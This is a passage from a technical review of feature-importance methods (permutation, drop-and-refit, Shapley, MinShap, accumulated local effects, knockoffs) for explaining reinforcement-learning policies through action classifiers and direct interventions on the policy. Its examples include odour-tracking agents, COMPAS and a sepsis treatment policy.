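A classifier refitted without M has to use S and is right 90% of the time, so M scores 0.10. Refitting without S loses no accuracy. M scores lower here than under conditional permutation because the old classifier still predicts from the redrawn M, while the new one uses S. If S agrees with M in a fraction a of time steps, where a is at least half, M's conditional score is 2a(1 − a) and its drop-and-refit score is 1 − a.

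In permute-and-refit importance, the analyst shuffles the column in the training data and trains a new classifier on the result. The column is now noise, so a good classifier learns to ignore it, and M again scores 0.10. Both classifiers have the same number of inputs, which makes a comparison between forests fairer, since each split in a forest uses a column from a random subset.

Hooker and Mentch applied this method to a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after refitting, presumably because other features carried much of the same information.

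Refitting avoids impossible rows, but it does not describe the original classifier. It measures how well a certain kind of model can do without the feature, and if the score is small, the difference between two training runs can be larger than the score itself. It also requires training a new model for each feature, which takes a lot of compute for a large network but not for a forest with seven inputs.

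### How the measures are related

Hooker and Mentch's second theorem compares these scores for a linear model fitted by least squares, when each feature's expected value is a linear function of the others. Let β_j be the feature's coefficient and δ_ij the error in row i when a regression predicts feature j from the other features. Summed over the rows, and apart from a small estimation error in the second line, the scores are:

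Conditional permutation: 2β_j² Σ_i Var(x_ij | x_{i,−j})

Drop-and-refit: β_j² Σ_i δ_ij²

As printed, the theorem gives twice the drop-and-refit value both for permute-and-refit and for a version that redraws the feature conditionally before refitting. The factor of 2 appears to be a mistake. A refitted linear model gives an uninformative column a coefficient close to zero, so it predicts as if the column were absent, and both scores should equal the drop-and-refit value.

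The ordinary score has the same form as the conditional one, but it uses the feature's total variance instead of the variance that the other features leave unexplained. In the earlier linear example, where the two features had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional score is 0.38, compared with an ordinary score of 2 and a loss of 0.19 from removing a feature.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove a similar relation that does not need a linear model. If the loss is squared error and μ(X) is the best possible prediction, then

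D_j = C_j / 2 = E[Var(μ(X) | X_{−j})]

For M, squared error gives a conditional score of 0.18 and a drop-and-refit score of 0.09, a ratio of exactly 2. With accuracy the ratio is not exactly 2, which is why the scores above were 0.18 and 0.10.

Suppose that S is an exact copy of M. Redrawing M given S always returns the original value, and a classifier trained without M can use S instead. Both measures therefore assign zero importance to both features, even though the action depends entirely on M. Hooker and Mentch suggest that one could undo this shrinkage in a linear model by dividing by the appropriate variance, but for exact copies that would mean dividing zero by zero.

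### Scoring features as a group

If the analyst shuffles M and S as a group, accuracy falls by 0.50, whether they agree 90% of the time or always. Dropping both and refitting gives the same result, since the new classifier can only guess. For the two linear features above, dropping either one adds 0.19 to the squared error per row, but dropping both adds Var(x_1 + x_2) = 3.8. Hooker and Mentch point out that single-feature scores don't show this joint value. They call removing or permuting pairs and then refitting the most reliable check they know of.

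The analyst has to choose the groups, and a group's score doesn't show how to divide the credit among its columns. Shuffling a group can still create impossible rows if the group depends on columns outside it, a problem that refitting avoids.

In Singh and colleagues' odour study, classifiers trained on the sensor readings alone were 10 to 18 percentage points less accurate than those that also used the four internal features. This loss is the drop-and-refit importance of the four features as a group. It is easier to interpret than the study's permutation scores, because no classifier had to predict from impossible combinations of feature values.

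### Testing whether a feature adds anything

Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) explain in *Semi-knockoffs* why a t-test is not a valid way to check whether a small drop-and-refit or conditional score could be due to chance. The test divides the average increase in loss by its standard error. If a feature adds nothing, the two sets of predictions become nearly identical. The differences between their losses then shrink towards zero in every row, so their variance vanishes along with their average, and the ratio need not follow the usual distribution. In the example, dropping S makes every difference exactly zero, so the t-statistic is 0/0. Existing remedies train the second model on separate data or inflate the variance, and both make real effects harder to detect.

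Knockoffs avoid the problem by giving each feature an artificial competitor. The analyst generates a synthetic copy of every feature without using the outcome. The copies must be such that swapping any feature with its own copy leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. She then computes a statistic W_j that is positive when the real feature looks more useful than its copy. For a feature that adds nothing, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, she picks the smallest threshold t for which

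(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the features with W_j of at least t.

This suits genetics better than an action classifier with seven inputs. With seven features, the left-hand side is at least 1/7, or about 0.14, so the method cannot select any of them at q = 0.1. It also cannot help when one feature is an exact copy of another. If S always equals M, the knockoff of M must always equal S too, so it is identical to M and the comparison is a tie.

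Semi-knockoffs test one feature at a time and work with any trained model. The analyst redraws feature j twice, once using a prediction from the other features and once using a prediction that also draws on the outcome. If the feature adds nothing, the outcome doesn't help to predict it, and the model should do equally well with either version. Otherwise, the version that used the outcome should give a lower loss. A rank-based test compares the losses row by row. In the M and S example, the action reveals M exactly, so the classifier makes no errors with the version that used the action and is wrong 18% of the time with the other.

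In simulations with 300 rows and 50 features, the test by Reyero Lobo and colleagues found more of the real effects than a comparable method that had to set data aside for testing, and it kept false positives under control. But the test treats rows as independent, so it would overstate the evidence if the rows were an agent's neighbouring time steps. Methods of this kind also usually assume that no feature is an exact function of the others. The crosswind reading and head direction would probably violate that assumption in constant wind.

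### Averaging over subsets of features

A drop-and-refit score measures what a feature adds when all the others are already available. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages what it adds to every possible subset. Let v(T) be the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the features in T, and d the number of features. The score is

φ_j = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

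where the sum runs over all subsets T that do not contain feature j. This is the same as adding the features in random order and averaging the gain when feature j arrives.

In the example, v is 0.5 with no features, 1.0 with M, 0.9 with S and 1.0 with both. M adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its average, 0.30, is its score. S adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 0.20. The scores add up to the full gain of 0.50, but S now gets two fifths of the credit for an action that doesn't depend on it. If S is an exact copy of M, each scores 0.25.

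A different kind of Shapley value keeps the model fixed and fills in the missing features with draws from their conditional distribution. It can also give credit to features that the model ignores. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* shows this with a linear model in which x_1 has a coefficient of 1 and x_2 has a coefficient of 0. When the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the formulas give 0.39 for x_1 and 0.20 for x_2.

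Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, replace the average with the minimum:

φ_j^min = min_T [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

M then scores 0.10 and S scores 0. Their own example is a chain in which x_1 influences x_2, x_2 influences x_3, and the outcome depends only on x_3 and noise. The Shapley values are 0.33 for x_1, 0.83 for x_2 and 1.83 for x_3. The minimum is 0 for x_1 and x_2, because they add nothing once x_3 is known, and 1 for x_3.

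The minimum is zero exactly when a feature is redundant, provided that a feature that adds nothing to one subset also adds nothing to any larger one. The two coin flips described earlier violate this condition. Neither coin predicts anything alone, so both have a minimum of 0, but dropping either one from the full set lowers accuracy by 0.50. An analyst relying on the minimum could therefore miss two features that matter only in combination.

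Zheng and Raskutti tested the method on four simulated problems with 20 features and 3,000 rows. It selected features more consistently than drop-and-refit. On a scale where 1 means identical selections in every run, it scored 0.98 against 0.71 on the first problem and 0.78 against 0.74 on the second. When they repeated drop-and-refit on many random subsamples and kept only the features it chose often, its accuracy was similar to the method's on three of the four problems, but it took much longer.

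### Giving correlated features their credit back

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* presents a measure that avoids extrapolation without reducing the scores of correlated features. The analyst divides a feature's range into intervals. In each row, she moves the feature only from one end of its interval to the other, while holding the rest of the row fixed, and records the change in the model's output. She joins these changes end to end to form curves across the whole range. The score is the variance of these curves. In a linear model, it equals β_j²Var(x_j), however correlated the features are.

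The paper tests this with 100 neural networks, each trained on 200 new rows containing two nearly identical features of about equal importance. On average, both local effects and ordinary permutation gave the right result. But the permutation scores, relative to their averages, varied two to four times as much between networks as the local-effect scores did. In the worst case, ordinary permutation gave the two features scores of 0.20 and 0.93 on a square-root scale, compared with 0.20 and 0.38 for local effects.

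The method suits smooth models and continuous features best. Noise in a forest's output can inflate some versions of the score. A feature with only two values has no small steps, so changing M from 0 to 1 while S stays fixed creates the same impossible pairs as a shuffle. The score also does not use the recorded actions, so it can be high for a feature that mostly makes the classifier's predictions worse.

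Du and colleagues try to trace the predictive signal that correlated features share. They convert the features into independent variables Z, measure how much each of these matters, and pass the credit back to the original features:

φ_l = Σ_k E[Var(η(Z) | Z_{−k}) × (∂g_l/∂z_k)²]

Here η(Z) is the expected outcome given Z, and g_l(Z) is the expected value of feature l given Z. When the features are normally distributed and the model is linear, this matches a known method of dividing the explained variance among the features. For example, if the outcome equals x_1, and x_2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x_1, the share for x_1 is 0.595 and the share for x_2 is 0.405, even though x_2 has no effect on the outcome.

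The answer also depends on how the analyst constructs Z. In this example, the shares approach 0.5 each as the correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues use a different Z in their example with exact copies, and each feature gets the full amount. They warn that a high score does not mean a feature is indispensable. A high score also does not show that the model uses the feature.

### Correction or new error?

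Researchers disagree about whether redundant features should get low scores. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, when x_1 and x_2 have a correlation of 0.9, their true conditional scores are 0.033 each, according to Borgonovo and colleagues. A feature with half their coefficient scores 0.044. Hooker and Mentch think this kind of reduction should be expected, since x_1 and x_2 can stand in for each other. The paper on accumulated local effects treats it as a failure as serious as extrapolation, because raising x_1 by one unit changes the prediction by the same amount, however strongly x_1 is correlated with x_2.

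Carolin Strobl's work shows how the debate has shifted. In 2008, she and her colleagues presented conditional permutation as a better reflection of each feature's true impact. In 2014, she co-wrote a letter with Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* called the ordinary score's treatment of correlated features "not outright wrong". In their example, clean hospital floors predict correct diagnoses only because well-run hospitals have both clean floors and trained staff. The floors could get a high ordinary score, which would surprise anyone used to regression coefficients.

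Debeer and Strobl argued in 2020 that no single measure is correct. For example, a company choosing one of two new medical tests to use alone should ask how well each predicts the disease by itself. If the company plans to use the new test alongside an established one, it should ask what each candidate contributes beyond the established test. Du and colleagues likewise argue that conditional scores are suited to selecting features, but not to dividing credit for a signal the features share.

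The case for accumulated local effects is strongest when the analyst wants to explain the model itself, but an action classifier is only a stand-in for the agent. If M and S are exact copies, chance can decide which one the classifier relies on, and a score that describes the classifier accurately only reflects that chance. Scores of zero for both features are then more accurate, provided that the analyst takes them to mean that either feature can replace the other, not that the agent uses neither. The chain example needs the same care because changing x_1 would change the outcome, even though x_1 adds nothing once x_3 is known.

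### Choosing a measure for an action classifier

The table gives the scores of M and S, in that order, for the classifier that outputs M. The scores are losses of accuracy, except in the last row, which gives the variance of the classifier's output.

| Question | Measure | S agrees 90% of the time | S is an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does this classifier lose if the column becomes noise? | Ordinary permutation | 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
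| What does this classifier gain from the part of the feature that the others cannot predict? | Conditional permutation | 0.18, 0 | 0, 0 |
| How much worse is a new classifier without the feature? | Drop-and-refit or permute-and-refit | 0.10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| What do the features contribute together? | Group permutation or group drop-and-refit | 0.50 for the pair | 0.50 for the pair |
| What does the feature add on average, over all orders? | Shapley value with refitting | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.25 |
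| What is the least that the feature adds to any subset? | MinShap | 0.10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| How much does the output vary as the feature changes? | Accumulated local effects | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0 |

For most action classifiers, drop-and-refit is the best choice, first for groups of related features and then for single features within each group. It doesn't require impossible rows or a model of how the features depend on one another, and the classifier is usually small enough to retrain many times. Seven features have only 127 non-empty subsets, so an analyst could train a forest on each subset, measure its accuracy on held-out episodes, and use these accuracies and the majority-class baseline to compute the drop-and-refit, group, Shapley and MinShap scores. She should repeat the training with several random seeds, since many of the differences will be small.

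In the odour study, one natural group would be the current odour reading and the three features calculated from past readings. If dropping all four greatly reduced accuracy but dropping any one of them barely changed it, the agent's actions would clearly be related to its odour history. The recordings would not show whether the agent tracks elapsed time, average concentration or something else that varies with both.

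## What a score shows about the policy

A high permutation score shows that one classifier relies on a feature. To conclude that the feature matters to the agent, an analyst has to establish three more claims:

1. The feature carries information about the action.
2. The policy uses the feature.
3. The feature affects the agent's success.

Each claim needs an assumption that the score does not test, and each can be false even when the one before it is true.

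### From reliance to information

A classifier can rely heavily on a feature that is statistically independent of the action. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the classifier uses it to remove unwanted variation from another feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give a simple example from brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). One channel measures the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x_1 = s + d, and another measures only the disturbance, x_2 = d. The difference x_1 − x_2 recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear classifier gives both channels equally large weights, although x_2 contains none of the signal.

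In another of their examples, the two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and the same mean in the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between its output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92. Permutation scores have the same problem as weights. With the variances in this example, the classifier is right 99% of the time, and shuffling the second channel lowers that to 88%, so the channel scores 0.11 even though it predicts the class no better than chance on its own.

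Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived a general formula for squared error. If x_1 is the class plus noise with variance s_1², and x_2 is only noise, the permutation score of x_2 is

2α²c²s_1²

where α is the classifier's weight on x_1 and c is the correlation between the two noises. The score is positive whenever the noises are correlated. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may still need the patient's age to interpret the reading.

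A classifier trained to predict an agent's actions might make a correction that the agent does not make. Suppose an insect turns according to its heading, and a swaying camera records the heading plus the sway. If the analyst includes a column for the sway, the classifier will subtract it from the recorded heading, and the column will get a high score even though the insect cannot sense the camera.

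A policy can also make such a correction itself. The odour agents apparently sense the wind relative to their own motion, so a policy that needed the ambient wind would have to correct for the agent's speed. If that speed were independent of the ambient wind, it would not predict the agent's turns by itself, but the policy would still use it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the outcome. That rule would correctly exclude the camera's sway, but it would also exclude the agent's speed.

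If a well-fitted classifier becomes less accurate on held-out episodes when the analyst refits it without a feature, it is safer to conclude only that the feature, in combination with the others, carries information about the action.

### Equally accurate classifiers

A score also depends on which of many good classifiers the analyst happened to train. Fisher and colleagues therefore consider every model in a chosen class F that predicts almost as well as a reference model f_ref. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event:

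R(ε) = {f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε}

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the good models in a class. If the highest reliance is low, none of these models relies much on the feature, and if the lowest is high, all of them do.

In the example where the sensor S agrees with the memory M 90% of the time, four rules predict the action with at least 90% accuracy: output M, output S, output 1 only if both are 1, and output 1 if either is. The ranges of their permutation scores depend on how much accuracy the analyst is willing to give up:

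| Lowest accuracy accepted | Range for M | Range for S |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.40 |

If she accepts 90%, she can no longer tell which feature matters more. Both ranges then start at 0, even though every accurate rule uses at least one of the features. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) shows such trade-offs by recording each good model's reliance on all the features together.

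Fisher and colleagues applied their method to a problem much like explaining a policy. COMPAS is a commercial model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and its formula is secret. They trained their own models to predict the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and accepted models whose loss was up to about 10% above the reference model's. Shuffling race and sex together multiplied the loss by 1.00 to 1.56. For age, prior record and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

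That conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on the features as much as COMPAS does, either directly or through proxies missing from the data. In a simulation, Fisher and colleagues fitted linear models to increasingly curved relationships. Their intervals were reliable under moderate curvature but missed the true reliance too often under strong curvature, and larger samples generally made such errors worse. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that importance measures computed over a Rashomon set can be unstable.

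Computing model class reliance for an action classifier would keep an analyst from trusting one arbitrary forest. But because proxies count towards the result, it would not show whether the policy uses a feature or something correlated with it.

### From information to use

Suppose the analyst never records M. The best classifier then outputs S and is right 90% of the time. As calculated earlier, S scores 0.40 with this classifier, even though the policy ignores S. Conditional permutation and drop-and-refit also give 0.40, since no other column can replace S. Model class reliance doesn't help either, because every classifier with 90% accuracy has to output S.

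S and M agree because they have a common cause, perhaps an object that the agent recorded in memory earlier and the sensor still detects.

Fisher and colleagues prove that permutation importance measures a causal effect under two assumptions. Let T be a feature with values 0 and 1, let C be the other features, and let Y_1 and Y_0 be the actions, coded as numbers, that the policy would take with T set to 1 and 0, respectively.

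- *Conditional ignorability:* among time steps with the same C, the value of T is unrelated to Y_1 and Y_0.
- *Positivity:* both values of T can occur at every value of C.

For squared error and the best possible predictor, shuffling T then raises the expected loss by

Var(T) × Σ_t { [E(Y_1 − Y_0 | T = t)]² + Var(CATE(C) | T = t) }

where the sum runs over t = 0 and t = 1, and CATE(C) is the average effect of T on the action at a given C. Leaving out M violates ignorability, because M determines the action and is related to S. If S is an exact copy of M, positivity fails.

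With a simulated agent, an analyst can rule out hidden common causes by recording everything that enters the network. The recurrent update has only two inputs, the previous hidden state h_{t−1} and the current observation x_t. If the classifier receives both in full, and a sensor reading still improves its accuracy after refitting, the policy must use that reading.

The same approach fails for internal features that the analyst calculates. Time since last odour is not an input to the network, so it cannot add information about the action once h_{t−1} and x_t are known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a minimal requirement that a feature's importance be zero exactly when it is independent of the outcome given the other features. By that standard, time since last odour would have zero importance even for an agent that tracked it perfectly. If the analyst leaves out the hidden state, the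 feature can score well, but this may be because it is correlated with some other variable in memory.

### Use without a score

A policy can also use a variable that scores close to zero, for example when another variable carries the same information. When S was an exact copy of M, the policy's own memory scored 0 with a classifier that read S.

A feature can also score low because it varies little. The formula above multiplies the effect of T by T's variance, so a feature that never varies scores zero however strong its effect would be. An example is the temperature in the heating controller's log that always showed 19°C. Rare events cause a milder form of the problem. The memory of the agent that turned in 5% of time steps scored only 0.095.

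The agent's actions also have to vary. *ReShap* (2026) tested simple models that imitate game-playing agents, and in two Atari games the recordings of one kind of agent contained fewer than two distinct actions. When an agent takes only one action, a classifier that always guesses that action is always right, so every feature scores 0. The recordings cannot show which inputs would have changed these agents' actions in other situations.

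A low score is therefore weak evidence against use unless the variable changed often during the recordings and no other column could replace it.

### From use to success

Singh and colleagues offer their analysis as a measure of importance "to actual task performance", although the classifier predicts only single actions. Accuracy counts every time step equally, but a wrong action may lose no future reward or make the whole task fail. Suppose a stand-in for the policy agrees with it on 99% of steps and picks a wrong action on the other 1%, at random. Over an episode of 300 steps, it would succeed about 5% of the time if any error made the task fail, and every time if all errors were harmless.

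A policy can use a variable that has little effect on its success. For example, when an odour-tracking agent loses the plume, a stored variable might determine whether it spirals left or right, but the agent might be equally likely to find the plume again either way.

Singh and colleagues don't make clear whether they used only successful episodes. If they did, every row in the table has the same outcome, and no calculation on the table can show what distinguishes success from failure.

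Researchers have measured agreement and reward separately for surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate a policy. An action classifier is one kind of surrogate. If it can act in the environment, researchers can compare its reward with the agent's. Qian and Zhao (2026) did this for agents that play two Atari games in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. They reduced the screen to 16 numbers and fitted decision trees and regressions to states near the boundaries between actions, using 36 states in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner.

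In Ms. Pac-Man, one logistic regression chose the same action as its agent in 82.9% of states but played poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its agent in only 54.7% of states, yet scored slightly higher. The two cases involve different games and training algorithms, so they don't show how agreement and reward are related in general. But the Ms. Pac-Man result shows that a surrogate can match most of an agent's actions and still miss what makes it successful. The odour classifiers could have the same problem, despite accuracies of 67% to 84%.

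In some tasks, even tiny errors matter. *ORCAID* (2026) fits sets of rules to policies with continuous actions and reports the error in the actions separately from the reward. In a stick-balancing task, some surrogates did worse or varied widely in reward, which the paper attributes to the large effect of small deviations on the stick's stability. A classifier with three bins for turns would not register such deviations.

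The same gap exists outside reinforcement learning. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in those predictions but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs. The surrogate matched the network's predictions closely but kept none of the network's advantage over the linear model.

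In a test with California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate explained roughly 65% of the variance in the network's predictions for both middle and high incomes. But it predicted prices less accurately than the network for middle incomes and more accurately for high ones. How closely a surrogate matches a model does not show how well either performs, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

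An analyst can make the scores reflect task performance more closely by weighting each error by the expected reward it loses. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that most methods for fitting surrogates only try to match the policy's behaviour. It uses the agent's estimates of future reward to measure "how much worse" the surrogate's actions are. A permutation score could likewise report the average expected reward lost through the classifier's errors after a shuffle, instead of the number of wrong predictions. It would still not show whether the policy uses the feature.

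### What an accuracy gain shows about memory

One conclusion about the policy does follow from the classifiers' accuracy. A policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation x_t alone, perhaps with some randomness. Let H be any set of features whose values are fixed before the agent acts. For a policy without memory,

P(a_t | x_t, H) = P(a_t | x_t)

The best possible classifier that uses x_t and H is then no more accurate than the best one that uses x_t alone. If adding H really improves accuracy, something besides the current observation must affect the action. In a recurrent network, the only other input is the previous hidden state, so memory affects the action.

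This argument doesn't depend on permutation importance, and it works even if the analyst hasn't recorded the variable the agent stores. But the classifier must receive the complete current observation, and every column must be recorded at the right time. For example, if the analyst recorded head direction just after each turn instead of just before, that column would reveal the turn even for an agent without memory.

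In the odour study, adding the four internal features raised accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points. The main alternative explanation for this gain is that the senses-only classifier was poorly fitted. The equation applies to the best possible classifiers, but the analyst has only the ones she trained, and an added feature may help them only by presenting the current observation in a more convenient form.

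Suppose an agent without memory turns left whenever w_y is greater than w_x. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it has to approximate this diagonal boundary with many small steps. In constant wind, head direction is closely related to both readings, so the tree might need fewer splits if it could also test head direction. Its accuracy would then rise even though the agent has no memory.

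To test this explanation, the analyst can first try more flexible models on the sensor readings and add columns calculated only from the current observation, such as w_y − w_x. She can also measure how large a gain poor fitting produces:

1. Train the best senses-only model she can, and have it predict a probability for each action at every recorded time step.
2. Draw an artificial action from those probabilities at each step. By construction, it depends only on the current observation.
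3. Train the original two kinds of classifier, with and without the internal features, on the artificial actions.
4. Compare the gain with the one for the real actions.

If the internal features add 1 point for the artificial actions and 10 for the real ones, poor fitting is not the main explanation. Singh and colleagues don't report such a check. Poor fitting could account for part of a gain as large as 18 points, but probably not all of it.

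Their study also has evidence about memory that doesn't rely on the classifier. They trained networks without recurrence that received the last 2 to 12 observations, and the recurrent agents did better in every wind condition, especially the hardest ones. Among the networks without recurrence, longer histories helped most when the wind changed often or the odour was sparse. This comparison measures success in the task, so it is more direct evidence than the importance scores that memory matters for performance. But it compares separately trained networks, so it does not show what a particular recurrent agent remembers.

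Singh and colleagues also calculated how long a small change in the hidden state would last. If each step multiplies the change by λ, its timescale is 1/|ln λ| steps, which is about 12 steps for λ = 0.92. Most timescales were no longer than about 12 steps, or half a second, but the longest in each agent ranged from 56.5 to 116.5 steps. These timescales measure how long information can persist in the network, not whether it affects the agent's actions.

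The accuracy gain also does not identify which stored variable affects the action. Suppose one agent counts the steps since it last smelled odour and starts searching after 21. Another keeps a moving average of the concentration with α = 0.2 and starts searching when the average falls below 0.005. If the average is always 0.5 when the odour disappears, it falls below 0.005 after 21 steps, since 0.5 × 0.8²¹ ≈ 0.0046. The two agents would then behave identically, and time since last odour would predict the start of the search perfectly for both, even though only the first agent stores it.

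If a weaker whiff left the average at only 0.05 when the odour disappeared, the second agent would start searching after 11 steps, while the first would still wait for 21. Recordings that happened to include weak whiffs could therefore be enough to distinguish these two agents, but not to distinguish an agent that counts steps from one that stores another variable that always changes with the count.

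## Changing what the policy receives

An analyst with a working copy of the policy can change one of its inputs and see whether the action changes. For the agent whose action always equals its memory M, feeding the policy false values of the sensor S does not change the action, so S scores 0. This is true even if S matched M in every recording and the action classifier happened to use S.

### Shuffling the policy's own inputs

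Permutation importance carries over to the policy with one change. There are no recorded labels to predict, so the analyst compares each action with the one the same policy takes on the unaltered input:

F_j = (1/n) Σ_t P(π(X̃_j, x_{t,−j}) ≠ π(x_t))

Here x_t is the full input at step t, X̃_j is a value of feature j from a random step, and π is the policy. F_j is the share of actions that change, so it cannot be negative. For the heating controller, which was on in 550 of 1,000 minutes, shuffling the temperature changes 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the actions.

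If the policy chooses partly at random, the analyst should compare action probabilities instead of the chosen actions. Otherwise, an agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin would differ from itself half the time, even without shuffling. For continuous actions, she can record the size of the change, such as the difference in degrees of turn. This also avoids grouping actions into bins, which hid small steering corrections in the odour study.

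*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this test to a policy that chooses treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COOL-MC is software that combines a trained policy with a model of its environment and calculates the exact probability of each outcome. The model comes from about 17,000 intensive-care records and has 716 clinical states, each described by 47 features such as age and blood pressure. In each state, the policy picks one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. Patients in the model survive with probability 0.8751 under this policy, the highest that any policy can achieve, compared with 0.633 under the worst possible policy.

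Gross shuffled each feature across the states and ranked the features separately for every state. A study of platelet stocks that uses the same software, *COOL-MC* (2026), gives a rule for such a ranking, in which the top feature in a state is the one whose permutation most often changes the action there. For the sepsis policy, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the top feature in 93.4% of states.

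This is better evidence that the policy uses a feature than a classifier's score is, because the shuffled values went into the policy itself while the other 46 inputs stayed fixed. But a ranking can't support Gross's further conclusion that the policy relies almost entirely on past dosing and hardly on the patient's condition. The top feature might change 30% of the actions in a state and the runner-up 25%, and the other 46 features together might matter more than the dose. Shuffling those 46 as a group would test this. Gross also calculates that every patient passes through a state where the dose ranks first, but this adds little because the dose ranks first in 93.4% of states and a patient only has to visit one of them.

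### Cutting an input's connections

Gross also removed features by pruning, which sets to zero all the weights from an input to the network's first layer. This has the same effect as always giving the policy a 0 for that feature, so the result depends on what 0 stands for. If a network had learned the heating controller's rule, pruning its temperature input would be like always reporting 0°C, and the heater would stay on. If the designer had rescaled the input so that 0 stood for 20°C, pruning it would keep the heater off.

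Gross also measured the effects differently, looking for changed actions after shuffling and recalculating the probability of survival after pruning. Removing the previous fluid dose lowered that probability more than removing any other feature. The two results need not have agreed, because the training procedure allowed the policy to choose among equally good treatments. In some states, a changed action may therefore not lower the patient's probability of survival.

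Tests like these can reveal faults that an agent's average performance does not. *COOL-MC* (2026) applied the same software to the upkeep of several bridges and found that the policy attended to the condition of bridge 1 no matter which bridge had deteriorated most. The paper suggests retraining with a network that treats the bridges interchangeably.

### One step or a whole run

Gross's shuffling is a one-step test that changes the input in a given state and records the resulting action. His pruning test is closed-loop, so the altered actions determine which states come next, and the test measures the outcome of the whole run.

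Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue in *BXRL* for measuring behaviour without running the agent. They define a behaviour as any number calculated from the policy, and their examples average some function of its output over a fixed set of observations. A driving policy's tendency to speed up behind a slower car could be such a number. This method takes little compute, adds no random variation between runs, and lets the analyst calculate how each weight in the network affects the behaviour. It deliberately leaves out the consequences of the agent's actions.

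The same share of changed actions can have very different consequences. If the heating controller runs in the house with a shuffled temperature reading, the heater is on in a random 55% of minutes. Before shuffling, it was on for 90% of night minutes and 20% of day minutes, so the nights are now too cold and the days too warm. In a cellar that needs heat 55% of the time around the clock, the shuffled controller would supply about the right amount, and a room that warms slowly would hardly change temperature. In a one-step test, shuffling changes 49.5% of actions in both places.

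*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) describes a closed-loop procedure for robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions. Whenever the policy needs an input, the procedure takes a current observation rather than a stored one and replaces the parts under test, so the effects carry through to everything the robot does and sees later. The score is the change in expected task success. To reduce noise, all runs that add inputs in the same order share a random seed, and one set of experiments averages over 128 orders.

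With a recurrent policy, a one-step test can miss delayed effects. If the analyst changes the odour reading at one step and keeps the recorded hidden state, she sees only the immediate response, but a whiff may alter a turn ten steps later. She can detect this by replaying the rest of the recorded observations and comparing the actions over, for example, the next 50 steps. However, once an action changes, the recorded observations no longer quite match what the agent would have sensed, and only a closed-loop run corrects this mismatch.

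### Shapley values for agents

A feature's Shapley value, described earlier for classifiers, is the average of what it adds to every subset of the other features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that its meaning for an agent depends on which quantity is divided among the features. Shapley values computed for the policy explain the agent's decisions but not its performance, and those computed for an estimate of future reward explain only that estimate. For example, if the same action is best in every state, no feature can help the agent perform better, but features still get credit for predicting future reward.

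*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the three uses with a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. The car turns right and reaches a second sign, which shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving, so it can expect 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map.

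What a feature adds depends on what the car is assumed to do without it. Beechey and colleagues average the car's behaviour over the states it visits that match the known features. With neither feature known, the car turns right with probability 0.5, since it turns right at one junction and left at the other. Either feature alone identifies the junction, so with one known, the car makes its usual turn with probability 1. The arrow's share of the first right turn is therefore ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25, and the distance gets the same. The table gives the values for the arrow and the distance, in that order.

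| Quantity explained | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn the car takes | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Expected points, through the car's actions | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction of the expected points | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

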